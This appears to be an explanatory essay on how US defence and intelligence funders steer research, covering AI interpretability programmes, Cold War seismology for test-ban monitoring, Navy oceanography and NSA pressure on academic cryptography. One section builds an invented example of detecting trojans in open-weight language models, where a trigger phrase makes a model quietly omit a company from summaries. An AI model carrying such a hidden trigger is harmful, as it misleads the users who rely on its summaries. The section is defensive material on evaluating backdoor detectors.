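# Defence funding for AI interpretability and the use of intelligence requirements to steer research

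## How a military or intelligence need becomes a research programme

Defence and intelligence agencies in the United States pay outside scientists for much of their research, and since the late 2010s some of that money has funded research into why AI systems behave as they do. Two prominent funders are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a part of the US defence department founded in 1958, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which opened in 2007 on DARPA's model to serve the intelligence agencies. Each picks a problem, publishes a description of it, and pays universities, companies and laboratories (the "performers") to work on it for a few years. The description largely settles in advance which results will count as success.

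Interpretability is research that explains an AI system's behaviour in terms people can check. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted, without anyone writing rules for it. A developer who reads the numbers learns almost nothing about why the model gave a particular answer.

One remedy is to have the system offer its user reasons. Software that guesses where someone took a photograph might add that the road markings and the plug sockets point to Denmark. Reasons like these are easy to read, but they can be wrong about the system even when they are right about the picture: the sockets may well be Danish, and the model may have ignored them. Other researchers therefore study the model's internal parts, looking for groups of numbers that rise whenever, say, Danish text appears. That shows what information is present inside the model. It doesn't show that the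 model uses it. For that, researchers run causal tests. They change one part, leave everything else alone, run the model again and watch the output. If the guess moves from Denmark to Germany, the part was doing some of the work. (If nothing moves, the result is harder to read, because the model may have a second route to the same answer.)

### Needs for information and needs for tools

The word "requirement" covers two different things in this field, and agencies use both to steer research.

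An intelligence requirement is a stated and ranked need for information. American agencies rank theirs through the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, from the Federation of American Scientists, called it "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing US intelligence. Its central table sets topics approved by the president against the countries and non-state groups relevant to them, as described in *ICD 204* (2007), an early directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Each pairing gets a priority, so the same topic can rank high for one country and low for another. The scale ran from 1 to 5 when the framework was introduced, according to *Reminder* (2003), a leaked National Security Agency notice to staff.

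ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, in the version of the directive that took effect in January 2021, sets out who decides intelligence priorities. Cabinet departments and the heads of the intelligence agencies submit their intelligence needs. A senior expert on each topic weighs the competing needs and recommends priorities. The president and the national security adviser determine the top tier. Only the director of national intelligence may change a priority, whether on their instruction, after a routine review, or when something new comes up. Collection requests carry codes that link them to the framework, and the priorities inform budgets.

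A technology requirement is a need for a tool the agency lacks. An analyst who must find out where kidnappers filmed a hostage has an intelligence requirement. If no software can work out the place from the street noise on the recording, the agency also has a technology requirement. The two often appear together. For example, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* urged the agencies both to collect more on rivals' technical capabilities and to automate their own work with AI. But the 2021 directive, which governs collection, analysis and spending, contains no step that turns a high-priority question into a research programme, so people have to make that connection themselves.

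The National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) records a 2021 workshop at which Eliahu Niewood of the MITRE Corporation complained of purchasing documents that run past 100 pages and leave the contractor no room to experiment. Lilian Alessa of the University of Idaho replied that requirements can also bring precision. Niewood recommended picking specific, quantitative problems and describing them in unclassified terms so that outsiders can think about them. DARPA and IARPA try to do roughly this by specifying the result exactly and leaving the method open.

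### The programme manager's method

DARPA has unusual freedom in how it turns a need into a programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) notes that its work is not tied to formal military requirements, the detailed specifications that govern the purchase of a weapon. Ideas come from its leaders or the armed services, when they describe a need, and from its roughly 100 programme managers, who are scientists and engineers from universities and industry, usually serving for three to five years. These managers create their own programmes, may skip peer review, and can end a project early, though the agency's leadership has to agree. Managers at the National Science Foundation, by comparison, generally inherit a programme and fund projects mainly by a review panel's rankings.

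To get a DARPA programme approved, the manager answers a set of questions that IARPA also uses. *The Heilmeier Catechism* (Shortridge, 2024) traces them to George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* (Autonomy Global) reports a short version that DARPA's current director, Stephen Winchell, gave in May 2026: what you are trying to do, without jargon; how people do it today; what insight makes your approach better; and which metrics would prove or disprove the idea. The last question shapes the research most, because a manager who can't name a measurement will struggle to get a programme.

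The next step is a "proposers' day", where researchers comment on the plan. The agency then publishes a solicitation, the public document that invites bids. This can include numerical targets before anyone has won a contract. For example, a March 2026 solicitation from DARPA (2026) has one table of metrics for building models that learn in real time and another for making that learning safe. The winning bidders are called performers. DARPA runs no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service, industry did 62 per cent of its research by value in the 2020 budget year and universities did 18 per cent.

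The programme manager sets milestones before work begins and uses them to decide whether each team keeps its funding. At IARPA, a separate test and evaluation team measures whether the milestones are met. For HAYSTAC, a programme on patterns of human movement, IARPA (2023) gave that job to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, MITRE and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said in *Quantum Leaps* (Trajectory Magazine, 2016) that testing took about a quarter of a programme's budget, or around $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified programme. He also estimated that a fifth of programmes, and as many as half of the individual research efforts, ended short of a solution, and thought a failure rate of only 10 per cent would mean the problems were too easy.

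The last step is handing the result to an intelligence agency that will use it, because IARPA does not deploy anything itself (IARPA, *About Us*). The agency that wants the tool therefore joins early: it advises before the programme starts, places people on the advisory team, plans the transition, and has a say in the metrics. This gives the eventual user real influence over the science, and not every scientist shares the user's interests. "The choice of what gets funded is guided by impact on national intelligence," Matheny told Government Executive for *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017), adding that academics have a broader set of interests and that the tension never goes away.

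Most of this account comes from the agencies' own officials, who naturally say the method works as intended. John Forte, who runs a research corporation affiliated with Virginia Tech, polled a small number of university researchers for the National Academies workshop. They called relations with the intelligence agencies "mediocre at best" and said that agencies rarely state requirements in a way that keeps the research aligned with the mission.

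### IARPA's five programmes of 2026

IARPA (2026) released five AI programmes on 29 April 2026. Its director, Russell Miller, said he wanted IARPA to be "the front door for the [intelligence community]'s emerging technology requirements". At the proposers' day in January, which drew more than 550 registrants, IARPA had attached a statement of "intelligence value" to each programme.

| Programme | Stated need | What performers build |
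|---|---|---|
| ARCADE | Faster design of electrical circuits | An assistant that reads datasheets and schematics and suggests components |
| COSMIC | Current geographic information and imagery that can answer analysts' questions | Regularly updated, layered models of places, in a form AI agents can use |
| DECIPHER | A grip on new slang, jargon and coded language | Software that spots unfamiliar terms and proposes definitions |
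| LocUS | The place where someone recorded a clip, when the metadata is missing | Geolocation from sound and image together |
| MOVES | Help for clinicians who diagnose neurological conditions from poor video | Algorithms that assess movement from awkward angles and through clothing |

MOVES shows how much a research problem can differ from the need behind it. IARPA's stated long-term goal is to develop tools that assess the health of individuals and whole populations from open-source data, although the programme resembles telemedicine research. A small set of movement disorders is a feasible first test of such tools.

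IARPA's draft plan *LocUS (Location Using Sound)* (2025) is the clearest example of a need being turned into numerical targets. Analysts need to know where a clip comes from, so the plan sets two provisional targets for the system. It must place 90 per cent of clips within 250 metres of the true location, and it must answer in under five minutes when the search area is a continent. Performers deliver working software five times in 15 months. After each delivery, an independent team tests the software, without a human operator's help, on clips that the performers have never seen.

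Interpretability is optional in the same plan. Performers may build in "Geolocation Explainability", plain-language descriptions of the features that bear on a location, but neither target measures it. Under the definition, the features "may be" ones the system used, so a description that helps the analyst would qualify even if the system had reached its answer some other way. IARPA's two stated purposes for the descriptions are to help analysts locate the clip and to raise their confidence in the output. Raising confidence helps only when the output is right, and a team under pressure to meet the 250-metre target has little reason to check whether its explanations are faithful.

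The five programmes are also short, running for 12 to 18 months according to the listing for the Department of the Interior's *Emerging Technology Accelerator (ETA) Program* (2026). Three to five years used to be typical at IARPA. The programmes use "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form of contract outside the normal purchasing rules. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) describes these agreements as a way to bring in commercial firms. This arrangement suits a company with a nearly finished product better than it suits a doctoral student. Forte's respondents had instead asked for more tasks that take longer than a few months.

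In July IARPA (2026) opened another route for outside proposals, a "Solutions Marketplace" where companies, universities and individuals pitch tools in five-minute videos and agencies can buy from those whose pitches pass review. Reviewers judge whether a tool could serve future needs in general, rather than whether it meets a specific requirement. IARPA (2026) invites pitches on subjects that include detecting poisoned training data, securing the AI supply chain and evaluating such defences.

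### An invented example: is this model safe to install?

Suppose an agency has downloaded a language model to summarise reports. Another organisation trained the model and released it as open-weight, meaning that anyone can obtain and run its trained parameters. The agency's security office has to decide whether to install the model.

"Safe" is too vague a word for a solicitation, so a programme manager would first ask what the office fears, which might include leaked secrets, invented facts and sabotage. Suppose the manager picks sabotage, and specifically trojans (or backdoors), which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a certain phrase might make the model leave a particular company out of every summary. The technology requirement is then a tool that takes in a model's parameters and reports whether the model contains a trojan.

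A test team then builds 1,000 models and plants trojans in half of them. Performers get 200 to practise on and are told which ones have trojans. The test team keeps the other 800 hidden. The target might be to catch 90 per cent of the trojaned models while wrongly flagging no more than 5 per cent of the clean ones.

How useful this result is to the security office depends on how common trojans are outside the test. If 1 per cent of the models the agency considers have a trojan, then among 1,000 models the tool flags 9 of the 10 with trojans and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. Only about 15 per cent of flagged models (9 out of roughly 59) therefore have a trojan. A pass is more informative, since it cuts the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. These figures assume that a real saboteur's trojans resemble the test team's. The result also does not cover the leaks and the invented facts, which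 the manager left out when narrowing the problem.

The target also does not require any understanding of the models. A performer could train a second AI system to sort good models from bad and hit both numbers without knowing what the sorter looks at. If the office wants to know why the tool flagged a model, the manager has to write that into the metrics. The tool might, for instance, have to name the trigger in 80 per cent of the models it correctly flags. The test team would then feed that trigger to the model and check that the hidden behaviour appears. A harder version would require the performer to find the internal parts responsible, switch them off, and show that the trojan stops working while the summaries stay good. Both versions test interpretability, and they cost more to run. IARPA's TrojAI programme addressed a real problem of this kind.

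### Fundamental, controlled and classified research

Three regimes determine how much of this work the public sees. One covers fundamental research, which is basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A 1985 presidential directive protects this category. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* promises that its awards for fundamental research carry no publication limits, export controls or citizenship rules, and that every solicitation will state whether the work qualifies as fundamental.

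Controlled research is unclassified, but the government restricts who may handle or release some of the information in it. DARPA reserves the right to withhold information such as the performance characteristics of military systems. Teams that handle controlled information need secure computers and often need paperwork to prove the computers are secure. In June 2026 DARPA amended its solicitation for *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) to update the wording on cybersecurity certification. Classified research requires security clearances for the people and usually for the building. Some of IARPA's programmes are classified, and so is its total budget.

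These rules determine who can take part as well as what they can publish. The University of California will not do classified research on its campuses or accept projects that exclude people by nationality. Randy Katz, then vice chancellor for research at Berkeley, told the National Academies workshop that he had turned away several million dollars in possible awards because of such exclusions. About 40 per cent of Berkeley's international graduate students came from China. But an intelligence agency can also fund entirely open work. A Berkeley laboratory developed Spark, a widely used open-source program for analysing large data sets, with National Security Agency money that passed through DARPA.

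A single programme can fall under all three regimes. In the invented example, a university team could publish its detection method as fundamental research. The test team would withhold its 800 models at least until the last evaluation, and might treat them as controlled afterwards. The agency would very likely classify the list of models it runs and any trojans the tool had missed, although other researchers would most need to see those misses to improve the tool.

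## Detecting Soviet nuclear tests and the growth of seismology

In the late 1950s the United States wanted to know whether it could detect Soviet underground nuclear tests. A buried explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and thousands of small earthquakes happen every year, so the question fell to seismologists. In 1958 only a few tens of institutions worldwide practised seismology, and national support for the pure science in the United States was about $0.7 million a year (Richards and Zavales, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, 1996). Politicians of the time compared the state of the field to the Stone Age, according to the US Geological Survey's *Forensic seismology* (1979). Within a few years American spending on seismology had risen about 25-fold, and scientists in many countries were using the results.

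### Geneva, 1958 and 1959

Alarm about radioactive fallout had pushed the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain into discussing a ban on nuclear tests. President Eisenhower would not open political talks until scientists had agreed on how to police a ban. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought this was a way of stalling, but he gave in, and experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958. They agreed fairly easily on how to catch tests in the air and the sea. For underground tests they had seismic records from exactly one, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons named Rainier. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

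The number of monitoring stations the world needed depended on the smallest explosion they had to detect. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. Two young American physicists wanted to identify 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton, which they calculated would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land stations, which was supposed to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the unidentified ones.

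The United States then ran more underground tests that October, and its seismologists concluded that the agreed system would reach its 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons. A second technical conference tried to settle the matter in late 1959. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), worked through the verbatim records and found that every scientist's position on the disputed questions matched his nationality. The Soviet scientists wanted to throw out readings from two Californian stations, and from all stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where they thought the measurements unreliable. The Americans kept everything. Choices of this kind produced two formulas for the magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

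- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The logarithm is zero at one kiloton, so the two sides disagreed by about half a unit of magnitude. This gap mattered because weak earthquakes vastly outnumber stronger ones. The American estimate implied that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton test, while the final Soviet estimate implied 3,000.

Barth doesn't accuse either side of lying, and he found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans were told to disagree. Although Hans Bethe favoured arms control and Albert Latter opposed a test ban, both Americans defended a theory that a large enough underground cavity could reduce an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. There were so few measurements that a competent scientist could defend either an optimistic or a pessimistic reading of them.

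Later measurements gave more support to the optimists. Formulas from 1981 and 1992, quoted by Richards and Zavales, give a one-kiloton test a magnitude of 3.92 in Nevada, between the two estimates, and 4.45 at the main Soviet site, above both. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, had told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the accepted figure was about zero. But the 1963 test ban, which covered the atmosphere, the sea and space, had already left underground tests legal, partly because seismology seemed inadequate. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the ban.

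### The Berkner panel and Vela Uniform

The pessimistic reading did, however, lead to more funding for seismologists. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, appointed a Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) under Lloyd Berkner and asked it how to improve the Geneva system without adding manned stations. After two days of meetings in January 1959, the panel suggested larger clusters of instruments, unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart, seismometers at the bottom of holes several thousand feet deep, and closer study of waves that travel along the Earth's surface. It added that governments had supported seismology less than many other sciences, and that vigorous research was certain to bring improvements nobody could yet predict.

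In March the panel outlined annual budgets of about $18 million, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, the government later spent the recommended amount on seismology, though not on the nuclear explosions. Barth puts the increase in the early 1960s at more than thirtyfold. Several of the panel's members, including Frank Press, Hugo Benioff and Jack Oliver, were seismologists whose field stood to gain, so it isn't surprising that they thought it deserved more money. But they were right about the unpredictable improvements. They would also have struggled to answer the questions that DARPA managers now face, because they promised useful knowledge without saying which measurement would prove the idea right.

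DARPA, then called ARPA, took on the research in 1959 as part of Project Vela. Vela Uniform, the part concerned with underground tests, paid for instruments, test explosions and a great deal of university science. Some early results corrected earlier estimates. The figure of 100 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, for instance, was based on records from 1932 and 1936, and better data reduced it to about 40. Researchers also found that placing a seismometer in a deep borehole improved the signal-to-noise ratio five- or tenfold.

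Vela Uniform was one of several causes of the field's growth. The National Research Council's *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969) also credits oil exploration, the general expansion of research after the Second World War and the International Geophysical Year, a civilian programme of shared measurement in 1957 and 1958. Meanwhile, Britain had started its own detection research at its atomic weapons establishment near Aldermaston.

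### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A monitoring network has to detect a signal, work out where it came from, and decide what caused it.

Seismometers have to pick out the signal of a nuclear test from background noise, since wind, waves and traffic keep the ground moving all the time. The detection threshold is the smallest magnitude that a network reliably detects. Each unit of magnitude represents a tenfold increase in the wave's amplitude, so lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 means finding signals a tenth as large. Clusters of seismometers help because a distant signal reaches all of them in a regular pattern, while much of the noise does not. The Berkner panel expected that increasing a cluster from 10 instruments to 100 would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5.

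The explosive yield that produces a given seismic magnitude depends on the local geology. In 1960, American negotiators proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which they thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. It later proved to be about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site, where the rock carried the signal better. A country could also weaken the signal by testing in loose sediment, where it would be about a seventh as large as in tuff, the volcanic rock of the early Nevada tests, but the explosion would probably leave a visible crater.

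Seismologists locate the source of seismic waves by comparing when P-waves, the fastest waves, reach different stations after travelling through the Earth's interior. They need to know how fast the waves travel, which varies from region to region. In December 1961 American scientists set off a three-kiloton device called Gnome about 350 metres deep in a salt formation in New Mexico. The seismic estimate of its depth was 130 kilometres, far deeper than anyone can drill, so Gnome would have counted as an earthquake under the rules then being discussed. Seismologists can use test explosions at known places to correct for such errors, but only in the regions where those explosions took place.

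The hardest part was identifying whether a signal came from an explosion or an earthquake. The Geneva experts had relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every station should record an initial upward movement, while an earthquake should produce a downward one at some stations. In practice, background noise often hid the first movement.

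The method that worked compares two kinds of seismic wave. Body waves, which include P-waves, pass through the Earth's interior, and their size gives the body-wave magnitude, mb. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface, and their size gives the surface-wave magnitude, Ms. An explosion is a brief push from a small space, whereas an earthquake is a slower slip along a fault and puts much more of its energy into long surface waves. An event with a large mb and a small Ms is therefore probably an explosion.

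For example, Robert Liebermann and Paul Pomeroy found that an American nuclear explosion in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of only 3.9. An earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. The gap of 2.2 units means the explosion's surface waves were about 160 times smaller (10 to the power 2.2). The average gap was smaller in a comparison of Nevada explosions and earthquakes, at 0.8 units, or a factor of about six, but the two groups were still separate at magnitudes down to below mb 4.

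In 1983 Lynn Sykes and colleagues reported that 90 per cent of seismic events with a body-wave magnitude (mb) of 4.5 or more could be identified as earthquakes from their position alone, because they were too deep or too far out to sea to be plausible nuclear tests. The other 10 per cent could be identified by comparing surface-wave magnitude (Ms) with mb. The Berkner panel had listed surface waves as promising in January 1959, but diplomats discussed almost only P-waves. Published evidence that comparing Ms with mb worked better began to appear in 1963, the year of the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

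### The worldwide network

Before 1960 most seismic records were on paper and rarely left the observatory that made them, and observatories used different instruments. Vela addressed both problems with the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network. The defence department paid for it, but a civilian agency, the Coast and Geodetic Survey, installed and managed it. The network originally had 123 stations, most of them outside the United States and many at universities and observatories already interested in seismology.

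Each station had the same six seismometers, three for rapid vibrations and three for slow ones, and a crystal clock corrected by radio time signals. The National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, a review from the 1970s, highlights one small refinement, a calibration pulse of known size at the start and end of every record. The pulse let seismologists directly compare recordings of the same wave from different countries. A central office microfilmed the records and distributed copies, and the network soon became the most widely used in the world, among both foreign and American researchers.

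The new stations also did the job the defence department wanted. Six of them recorded the Soviet Union's first underground nuclear test, in October 1961.

The largest scientific benefit was to plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates that move. During the 1960s, the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located and the precision of those locations both rose three- to fivefold. The earthquakes fell in narrow, nearly continuous belts that mark the edges of the plates. Seismologists can also work out which way a fault slipped from the pattern of an earthquake's waves, if stations on many sides have recorded it. With the new data, inconsistencies in these determinations fell from about 20 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The results confirmed the new theory's prediction that the sea floor along certain fractures moves in the opposite direction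 to the one geologists had assumed. Studies of deep earthquakes beneath island chains suggested that old plates sink there under their own weight.

Defence support did not last. By 1967 the network had reached its full size at a cost to Vela Uniform of about $9 million, and the programme began to withdraw. Running the stations cost less than $1 million a year, but no civilian agency had that sum in its budget. The National Science Foundation and others kept the network alive with partial grants, and by the time of the National Academies review three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a maintenance visit. The National Research Council's 1969 committee, chaired by Jack Oliver, who had sat on the Berkner panel, complained that Vela was also cutting its support for basic research. These complaints came from people seeking money, but the missed maintenance visits are strong evidence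 of neglect. Vela Uniform had paid for a scientific instrument to meet an intelligence need, and no one was made responsible for maintaining it.

### Navy money and the oceans

Naomi Oreskes (2020), a historian of oceanography, is much more critical of military funding than the seismologists, who were grateful for it. *Science on a Mission* examines what American marine scientists did with decades of US Navy money. Her question belongs to a wider dispute among historians over whether military funding distorted American physics. Oreskes accepts that the Navy made great discoveries possible. It needed to know how sound travels under water and what the sea floor looks like, so scientists learned a lot about deep currents and undersea mountains. But she objects that other questions went unasked.

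Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* describes one of the book's examples, a 1965 proposal by the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich to use *Alvin*, a Navy-funded research submarine, to look for giant squid. Sea life was not a Navy priority, and Japanese scientists took the first underwater pictures of a live giant squid only in 2004. A more serious gap in knowledge was the effect of underwater noise on animals. When oceanographers later proposed to measure ocean warming by sending loud pulses of sound through the water, marine biologists and members of the public objected that this might harm whales and other mammals. Issues in Science and Technology's *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* reports that the opposition surprised the oceanographers, who had little credible evidence with which to answer it.

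Melbourne Briscoe, an oceanographer and former official at the Office of Naval Research, attacked Oreskes's book in the journal *Oceanography*. By his account, the office looked for the most capable people and let them study what they liked. In the early 1970s, he and his colleagues at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution won Navy grants and later came across a document in which Navy staff had made up a military relevance for their work to justify the spending. He argues that no funder can pay for everything, so turning down a squid hunt proves little. He also thinks Oreskes confuses the harm done by secrecy with that done by directed funding, and points out that he funded studies of sound and marine mammals while at the office.

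Briscoe makes a good case that individual scientists were free, but Oreskes's argument doesn't need anyone to have taken orders. He says himself that the Navy narrowed the field by choosing broad areas such as physical oceanography and geophysics. If the main funder picks the best physical oceanographers and leaves them alone, the country will end up with excellent physical oceanography and not much marine biology. His memories are also awkward evidence. Watkins and Ohnesorge, in *Science on a Mission*, a 2023 review of the book, stress her finding that scientists retold their own history so as to play down the Navy's part in it. (Briscoe has a fair reply here, which is that letters in archives can mislead too, especially letters asking for money.)

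His distinction between secrecy and direction is still useful, because secrecy caused harm of its own. The Navy classified much of its sea-floor data and gave clearances only to US citizens. Watkins and Ohnesorge report Oreskes's conclusion that this slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics, because scientists who had the evidence could not discuss it openly. Some published deliberately blurred maps to get around the rules.

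### Why the earthquake records stayed open

The same theory thus benefited from one military programme's records but had to wait for another's, largely because the sponsors had different needs. A detailed chart of the sea floor is most valuable to a submarine fleet when the other side doesn't have it. Keeping a seismogram from Bolivia secret gives nobody a similar advantage.

To detect tests, the United States also needed instruments on foreign soil and local scientists willing to look after them, because it could not cover the globe from its own territory. Those scientists got modern equipment and access to the other stations' records, and their institutions contributed perhaps $6.5 million. The instruments had to match, because comparing surface-wave magnitude (Ms) with body-wave magnitude (mb) is worthless if each station measures differently. Identifying explosions also required a good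 knowledge of ordinary earthquakes. Seismologists already wanted to study these, although the intelligence agencies treated them as background to be removed.

Not all of the research was open at first. The Nevada comparison of explosions and earthquakes dates from 1971, but its results came out only several years later. Monitoring also remained political, even with good data. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how technical arguments about monitoring again served political ends in the negotiations of the 1980s. Sykes, who testified at five or more congressional hearings, met resistance to the idea that seismology could detect tests reliably. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, he recalls that "exceedingly conservative people" were especially numerous at DARPA, the agency that had paid for the network. But he could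 argue with them using measurements that other seismologists could check.

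## The NSA and academic cryptography

An intelligence agency benefits from being able to break a code only while the code's users think it is safe. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects American ones, therefore had a reason for secrecy that the sponsors of seismology lacked. Until the 1970s it had a near-monopoly on American cryptography, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Then banks began to need encryption, and university computer scientists began to study it. Most of these researchers had neither an NSA contract nor a security clearance, so the agency could not simply order them to keep their work secret.

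### The encryption standard and its 56-bit key

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, asked developers for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. Few replied, so the bureau asked again in August 1974, and IBM submitted a cipher that grew out of work on cash machines. The government's expertise in cryptography was at the NSA, so the bureau asked the NSA to help judge the entries. In 1977 the bureau adopted IBM's cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

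A DES key is a string of 56 ones and zeros, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. An eavesdropper with a fast enough machine can try them all, and removing one bit from the key halves the work. Critics suspected the NSA of wanting a key short enough for its own computers to search. They also suspected a "trapdoor" in the S-boxes, eight tables that scramble the message, because IBM would not fully explain how it had designed them.

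Congressional staff investigated in late 1977 and published their conclusions in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). They found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. IBM said it had kept silent because the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the cipher and had asked the company not to discuss it. The staff's public summary does not explain why the NSA wanted a shorter key.

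Whether DES's 56-bit key was long enough depended on the price of computers. At a workshop in August 1976, bureau officials said that their own machines would need 17,000 years to try every key. Most participants thought that a special-purpose machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and take six months to ten years to search the keys. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could finish the search in a day. Most of the scientists the Senate staff consulted expected DES to be safe for at least five to ten years. These views differ less than they seem to, since ten years from 1977 is 1987. Eight more bits would have lengthened the one-day search to 256 days.

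*Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*, by Branstad, Gait and Katzke, describes a second workshop, held that September, where specialists examined the cipher's mathematics. They thought it sound, but complained that they could not assess it fully without IBM's design criteria.

### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium with several important papers on cryptography. He warned that presenting them might break the law on arms exports, under which military cryptography counts as a munition. Meyer was a member of the institute and gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA.

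The symposium went ahead. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would stand behind them. The government took no action, and the Senate staff concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. Bobby Inman, the admiral who directed the NSA, cited this finding when he denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarship.

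Researchers had no easy way to stay out of trouble. Martin Hellman, whose Stanford group was working on new ciphers, had already asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, and its staff would not tell him.

The secrecy orders were a more direct use of government power. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the principles of his invention secret. If he disclosed them to anyone except federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason, no end date and no indication of how he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they had hoped to sell. After protests and considerable press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June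 1978 and the engineers' in October.

The export and patent laws apply no matter who paid for the research, so a scientist could not escape them by refusing defence money. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no government harassment of researchers, but its staff thought the vague rules created an uncertainty "not conducive to creative scholarly work". They published this in April 1978, at about the time Davida's order arrived.

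### The NSA's case for restraint

Inman nonetheless wanted researchers to withhold some results. The government had serious reasons, which Wallerstein sets out. A foreign government could use a published cipher that the NSA could not break. It could also learn from a published attack that its existing cipher was vulnerable and replace it, and the NSA would lose a source that might have taken years to develop. Or it could try the same attack on American codes.

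Codes also stay in use for decades. In 1982 the United States still relied on some encryption equipment from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030. Engineers kept old machines working with small modifications. A theoretical paper could shorten the life of all this hardware at once, and nobody could retract its ideas once foreign cryptographers had read them.

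This reasoning also explains the NSA's unhelpful answer to Hellman, since a list of forbidden subjects would have revealed much about what the agency could do. But the NSA was then asking scientists to defer to warnings about dangers it would not describe, and they could not tell a well-founded objection from an overcautious one.

The strongest argument for open research also concerned national security. Businesses were coming to depend on electronic communication, and officials worried that foreign agents could cause economic chaos by altering financial data. Good commercial encryption was a defence against this, and developing it required researchers who could publish and criticise each other's work. The NSA accepted at least part of this argument, since it recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds.

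### Who should pay Leonard Adleman?

Most of the money for open research came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency. In 1975 one of its grantees asked whether only the NSA could legally fund cryptography, and the foundation's lawyers found no basis for such a restriction. Two NSA representatives visited the foundation in May 1977 to discuss coordination. A programme officer there agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review, but said the foundation would ignore any recommendation against funding that came without reasons.

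In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had invented the RSA cipher with Adi Shamir. RSA lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key. The NSA had concluded that Adleman and Rivest's results would probably seriously harm national security if openly published. It suggested that both men contact the agency about funding instead.

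The New York Times put the dispute on its front page on 27 August. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the mathematician Susan Landau compared the moment to Los Alamos for physicists and the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA for biologists, and wrote that mathematicians had been free of such restraint until then. An offer of money understandably caused alarm, because the prospective sponsor had just said that it did not want the results in print, and a researcher who accepted would have had to negotiate publication with it.

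The foundation itself funded Adleman in December 1980, on the condition that he report any results that might need classifying, let the foundation review them before publication, and wait up to 60 days for a decision. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and it saw no need to do more. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, under different wording and more than a year after Inman's letters.

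The NSA made its first award for open research in the 1982 budget year. Richard Atkinson, director of the National Science Foundation, had suggested in 1978 that the NSA start a small unclassified programme. The foundation cooperated, and the two agencies jointly funded one project. By then researchers could apply to either agency, which protected them more than any promise from a single funder could.

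### Voluntary review before publication

In 1980 the American Council on Education used the foundation's money to set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise on publication. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered making authors submit every cryptography paper to the NSA, but rejected the idea partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of the members had sought a clearance, so they had to work on the assumption that some restraint was needed.

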